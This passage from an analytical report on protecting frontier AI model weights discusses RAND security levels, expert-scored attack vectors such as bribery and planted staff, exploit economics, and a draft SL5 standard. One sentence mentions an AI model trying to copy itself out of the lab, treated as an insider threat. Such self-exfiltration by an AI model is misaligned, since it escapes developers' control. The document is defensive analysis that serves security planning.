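RAND compiled a list of 38 attack vectors from published cases and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system and bypassing it. The other five are physical break-ins, supply chain attacks, attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, and human intelligence, such as bribing or planting employees.

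The experts then helped score each vector from 1 to 5 for each tier of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores for human intelligence:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
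| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access the organisation has approved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

RAND first placed each control in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it defends against, then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts. The initial rule puts defences against bribery in SL3, where an insider threat programme first appears, and defences against planted candidates in SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for the three lower attacker tiers and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

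The scores are judgements of feasibility, not costs. A lab can't infer from a 4 for bribery whether the bribe would be $50,000 or $5 million. The experts considered whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk, but they combined that with other factors in a single score. Each score is also for an attack on an average technology company with only SL1 security, so a lab can't use it to work out how much one more control would help.

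A vector with a score of 1 still matters because attackers can try more than once. If ten independent operations each had a 20% chance of getting past a barrier, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success in this way. It estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against one lab.

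### One level before the next

RAND wants labs to defend against every category of attack, because strength against one does not make up for gaps in another. A lab should have mature controls at one security level before it pays for the next, because cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. For example, SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the staff if that is more, and SL4 calls for about 100.

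This is close to the best plan for the developer with four paths, which raises the cost of the cheapest path first and then raises tied paths together. But a security level doesn't correspond to a single cost of attack, because SL3 has to stop both a gang with $1 million and a disgruntled employee with a valid pass and hardly any money. RAND's experts also agreed more about which controls belong in each level than about which ones contribute most to security. A lab could therefore reach SL3 without knowing which parts of its spending had raised the cost of theft.

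RAND also requires a minimum number of independent layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security. This standard is much stricter than counting controls and guards against common-cause failures.

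The number of layers rises because stronger attackers have more ways to break a layer that looks sound. RAND expects OC3 attackers to have an occasional zero-day, OC4 attackers to have many, and OC5 attackers to produce them quickly. Two, four and eight are round numbers based on expert judgement, so a lab shouldn't assume that its eighth layer is worth as much as its second.

### What the experts disagree about

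The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states.

If either view is right, SL4 and SL5 controls add nothing against that kind of operation, because the attack already fails at SL3 on the optimistic view and succeeds even at SL5 on the pessimistic one. Spending more to stop the strongest states makes sense only if the truth is between the two views.

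The public record can't settle this. The two leaks RAND counted, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, were publicly visible, but a spy agency would keep its copy secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, up to 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies.

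Experts disagreed just as much about limits on outbound data. Some called them extremely useful, with little loss of productivity, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work. RAND suggests that SL4 hardware should let out no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to leak. But RAND advises labs to assume that a useful copy is a tenth of the full size or smaller, since a thief can compress the weights or settle for part of them. That cuts the time to two years or less.

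In their later study of research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts' opinions depended partly on their background. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether the marginal benefit justified the cost.

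For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked areas of work by importance and by cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing, which protects data inside a secure part of the chip while the chip is using it, came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness. The top three on that list were a shared library of security resources, specifications for red teams and incident response plans.

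These are projects for the whole field rather than purchases for one lab. The paper also discloses a conflict of interest, since several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming. Even so, the two rankings are a useful warning that the most important control may not be the best use of the next dollar.

### Tools the attacker already owns

A state that has already built its hacking tools for other targets pays only the marginal cost of using them again. That cost isn't zero, because each use risks exposing the tool. If u is the cost of carrying out one more attack, q the chance that defenders discover the tool, and R the cost of replacing it, then

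marginal cost = u + q × R

Suppose the developer with four paths has already spent $8 million, so that paths A, B and C would each cost an attacker $6 million and D would cost $10 million. Of the $6 million for path A, $5 million pays for developing a software exploit and $1 million for everything else. A gang that starts from nothing pays the full $6 million. A state that already has the exploit, and runs a 10% risk of losing it, has an expected cost of $1 million plus 10% of $5 million, or $1.5 million.

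The developer could improve its defences on path A in several ways:

| Change to path A | Cost to a gang with no exploit | Cost to a state that has one |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| New exploits cost twice as much to develop | $11 million | $2 million |
| Chance of exposing the exploit rises to 50% | $6 million | $3.5 million |
| Different software, on which the old exploit fails | $6 million | $6 million |

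The gang's cost doesn't change with the risk of exposure because the example assumes the gang will use the exploit only once. The last row assumes that an exploit for the new software also costs $5 million and that the state has no other use for it.

Making exploits harder to develop has by far the largest effect on the gang and the smallest on the state. Even the $500,000 it adds to the state's cost applies only if the state would have to replace a lost exploit. A state with several spares could lose one with little consequence, so the control would raise the cost of developing a new exploit but add almost nothing to the cost of the attack.

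An attacker could plausibly have spare ways in. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported flaws at any time. Over nine years, makers and researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL, software that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. A state may also have access it obtained for another purpose, such as a hidden implant in a supplier's equipment. According to documents that RAND cites, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants.

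### The draft standard for SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. By then, several labs had promised stronger protection for more dangerous models in voluntary policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such policies often defined levels of protection by the attackers a model had to withstand. RAND noted that they had not yet set out concrete security measures, which was one reason it proposed its own.

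The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force begins to specify SL5, the top level. The task force is a non-profit group founded a year earlier that includes security engineers from leading labs. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the draft, but it says that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it, and it doesn't commit any lab to SL5. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

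The draft addresses the same attacker as RAND's top tier. Its main use case is a lab close to automating AI research, so it covers research and software as well as weights, and sabotage as well as theft. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider, but leaves the controls specific to that threat for a later version.

Under the draft, the lab's most sensitive work takes place on a network with no outside connection. The enclaves that hold the weights run only code that the lab has tested and signed, and nobody can write and run code interactively inside them. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the wider network. Only staff with the highest internal clearance can enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

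Parts of this need equipment that labs can't yet buy. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, but the versions for AI chips didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip. The 2026 draft reports that chip makers still exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for. It recommends that labs approach chip makers while new chips are still being planned, because security features take years to develop and a lab can't influence a design once it is finished.

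The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a state's spies without the government's help. If a state can reliably place or recruit two cleared employees, the network controls won't raise its cost of stealing the weights above the cost of placing or recruiting them.

### Six ways a control can add nothing

If a lab adds a control and finds that stealing the weights is no more expensive, the cause could be any of six problems, which need different remedies.

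| Why the control adds nothing | How the lab can tell | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper path remains | Testers go round the control and get in as cheaply as before | Harden or close the path they used |
| Many paths tie for cheapest | After each repair, testers find another way in at about the same cost | Remove paths, or buy a control that covers most of them |
| Layers share a failure | One account, supplier or flaw gets testers past several layers | Separate the existing layers |
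| The attacker already owns the capability | The control makes new tools harder to build, but old ones still work | Replace the software those tools attack, or improve detection |
| An alternative is cheaper | Competitors get similar results without the weights | Make the alternative harder, or save the money for unreleased models |
| The control opens a new way in | The control's supplier or administrators can reach the weights | Take away that access, or choose a simpler control |

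A control that opens a new way in is the most urgent problem because it can make theft cheaper than it was before the lab spent anything on security. RAND's catalogue of real attacks includes the 2021 hack of the security camera maker Verkada, which exposed 150,000 cameras in places such as jails and Tesla factories, and a breach at the login provider Okta, which said that hundreds of its customers were affected. For this reason, RAND advises organisations at the lower security levels to rely on established products, since security systems they build themselves are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

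When testers avoid a new control, the lab can't tell at first whether they had one cheap path left or many equally cheap ones. It can find out by hardening the path they used and testing again. If the cost of getting in jumps, that was the only cheap path left. If it barely moves, there are probably many others that cost about the same, and hardening them one by one will be slow and expensive.

Bribery is a good example of tied paths, because everyone with access to the weights is a separate path. Suppose each person's price is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $10 million. With n people, the lowest price is on average

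$10 million ÷ (n + 1)

The cheapest bribe averages about $10,000 if 1,000 people have access, $196,000 if 50 do and $476,000 if 20 do. If two people must act together, the thief has to bribe the two cheapest, which costs about $588,000 on average when 50 people have access. These figures are too low, because real people don't have fixed prices and a spy who approaches the wrong one may get caught. But they help explain why some of RAND's experts cared so much about the number of people with access. Cutting it from 1,000 to 50 raises the cheapest bribe almost twentyfold, and a lab could hardly raise it that much by paying everybody more.

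Attackers who switch to a cheaper alternative may leave signs where the security team doesn't look. The distillation campaigns described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) used answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so a team that monitors only the servers that store the weights would see nothing unusual. It would also need information from the people who run the service customers use, who might see thousands of new accounts asking similar questions.

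Shared failures are the easiest of the six to miss, because each layer may pass its own test. In a better test, suggested by RAND's definition, the lab gives its testers everything they would have after defeating all the other layers, including the administrators' passwords, and checks whether the remaining layer still stops them.

### Fifteen million dollars against a gang and a state

Suppose the developer has another $15 million to spend and is considering two plans. Paths A, B and C still cost $6 million for an attacker who starts from nothing, and D costs $10 million. Each dollar spent hardening a path adds a dollar to the attacker's cost, and a theft would cost the developer $60 million.

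It could spread the money over all four paths, bringing each to $10.75 million. Or it could remove path A by spending $6 million to replace the software that path depends on, and use the other $9 million to bring B, C and D to about $10.33 million each. Spreading the money looks slightly better at these prices.

A gang that will pay up to $5 million for the weights has already given up because theft costs $6 million, so neither plan makes the developer any safer from it. If the gang were the only threat, the developer should keep most of the money, pay for a test to check that theft really costs $6 million, and hold some in reserve in case attacks get cheaper. For example, if AI halved the cost of each of the three network paths to $3 million, the gang could afford them again, and the developer would need to spend $6 million to raise all three to $5 million.

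The state has its ready-made exploit for path A, so theft currently costs it $1.5 million. If the developer spreads the money and uses A's share to make exploits harder to develop, the state's cost rises only to about $2 million. If the developer replaces the software instead, the state has to use another path and pay $10.33 million.

| | Theft costs the gang | Theft costs the state |
|---|---|---|
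| No further spending | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Spread over all four paths | $10.75 million | about $2 million |
| Replace the software on A, then harden the rest | $10.33 million | $10.33 million |

The replacement plan raises the cost of the theft to just above the $10 million budget that RAND assumes for a standard state operation. The state would then have to make the theft one of its few top priorities. If it does, it can spend up to $1 billion, and the $15 million won't stop it. Raising the cost of each of the three remaining paths to $1 billion would bring the total bill to nearly $3 billion.

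Whether to spend the $15 million therefore depends on how badly the state wants this model. If an attacker that can afford the theft always succeeds, the plan pays for itself when the chance that the state would mount a standard operation but not a top-priority one is above 25%, since 25% of $60 million is $15 million. A developer that thinks the state would either ignore the model or mount a top-priority operation has no reason to expect the spending to help.

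The example also assumes that the state has no ready-made tools for the other paths. If it has one for B, theft might cost it $1.5 million again. States have the most reason to stockpile exploits for popular software, because they can use them against many targets. A lab that faces state attackers gains something by running less of that software near the weights, and RAND thinks custom security work becomes worthwhile from about SL3 upwards. A small company that tried this would probably end up with more flaws than it started with.

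### Buying the slow items early

In the four-path example, money spent defending a path that is already expensive to attack adds nothing while a cheaper one is open. Taken literally, this means a lab should finish work on passwords and software updates before it thinks about secure buildings. RAND makes an exception for a lab that has to climb several security levels within a few years. That lab should find the controls that take longest to put in place and begin them while still working on the lower levels.

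For example, suppose a lab can harden its weaker paths in one year, but it also needs a secure building that costs $20 million and takes three years to build. The building adds no security until it is finished. The lab will reach the protection it wants in three years if it starts both projects now, or in four if it does one after the other.

Suppose the extra year of protection would save $15 million in expected losses, and paying for the building a year earlier costs $2 million in interest. Starting now then gains $13 million if the lab turns out to need the building, but wastes $20 million if the lab would have found out within the year that it didn't need it. The lab should start now unless the chance of finding that out is above about 39%.

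The case for starting early is stronger if the lab can stop partway. Suppose the first year goes mostly on design and permits and costs only $5 million. The lab would lose only that amount by cancelling then, so starting early makes sense unless the chance that it won't need the building is above about 72%. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly suggest that labs which may need the highest security levels should identify the slow items and plan for them now, even if they won't finish them for years.

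Thiergart and colleagues devote the whole first version of their standard to requirements such as shielded buildings, staff vetting and checks on hardware suppliers, because a lab can't add these at short notice. Chips may take the longest, since the lab has to wait for another company to design them.

Starting a slow project early helps only if the lab also closes the attacker's cheaper paths by the time the project is finished. If a lab spends $20 million on a secure building that opens after three years, but a forgotten copy of the weights is still on an office computer, theft is no more expensive than before. The lab needs a deadline for the cheap repairs as well as for the building.
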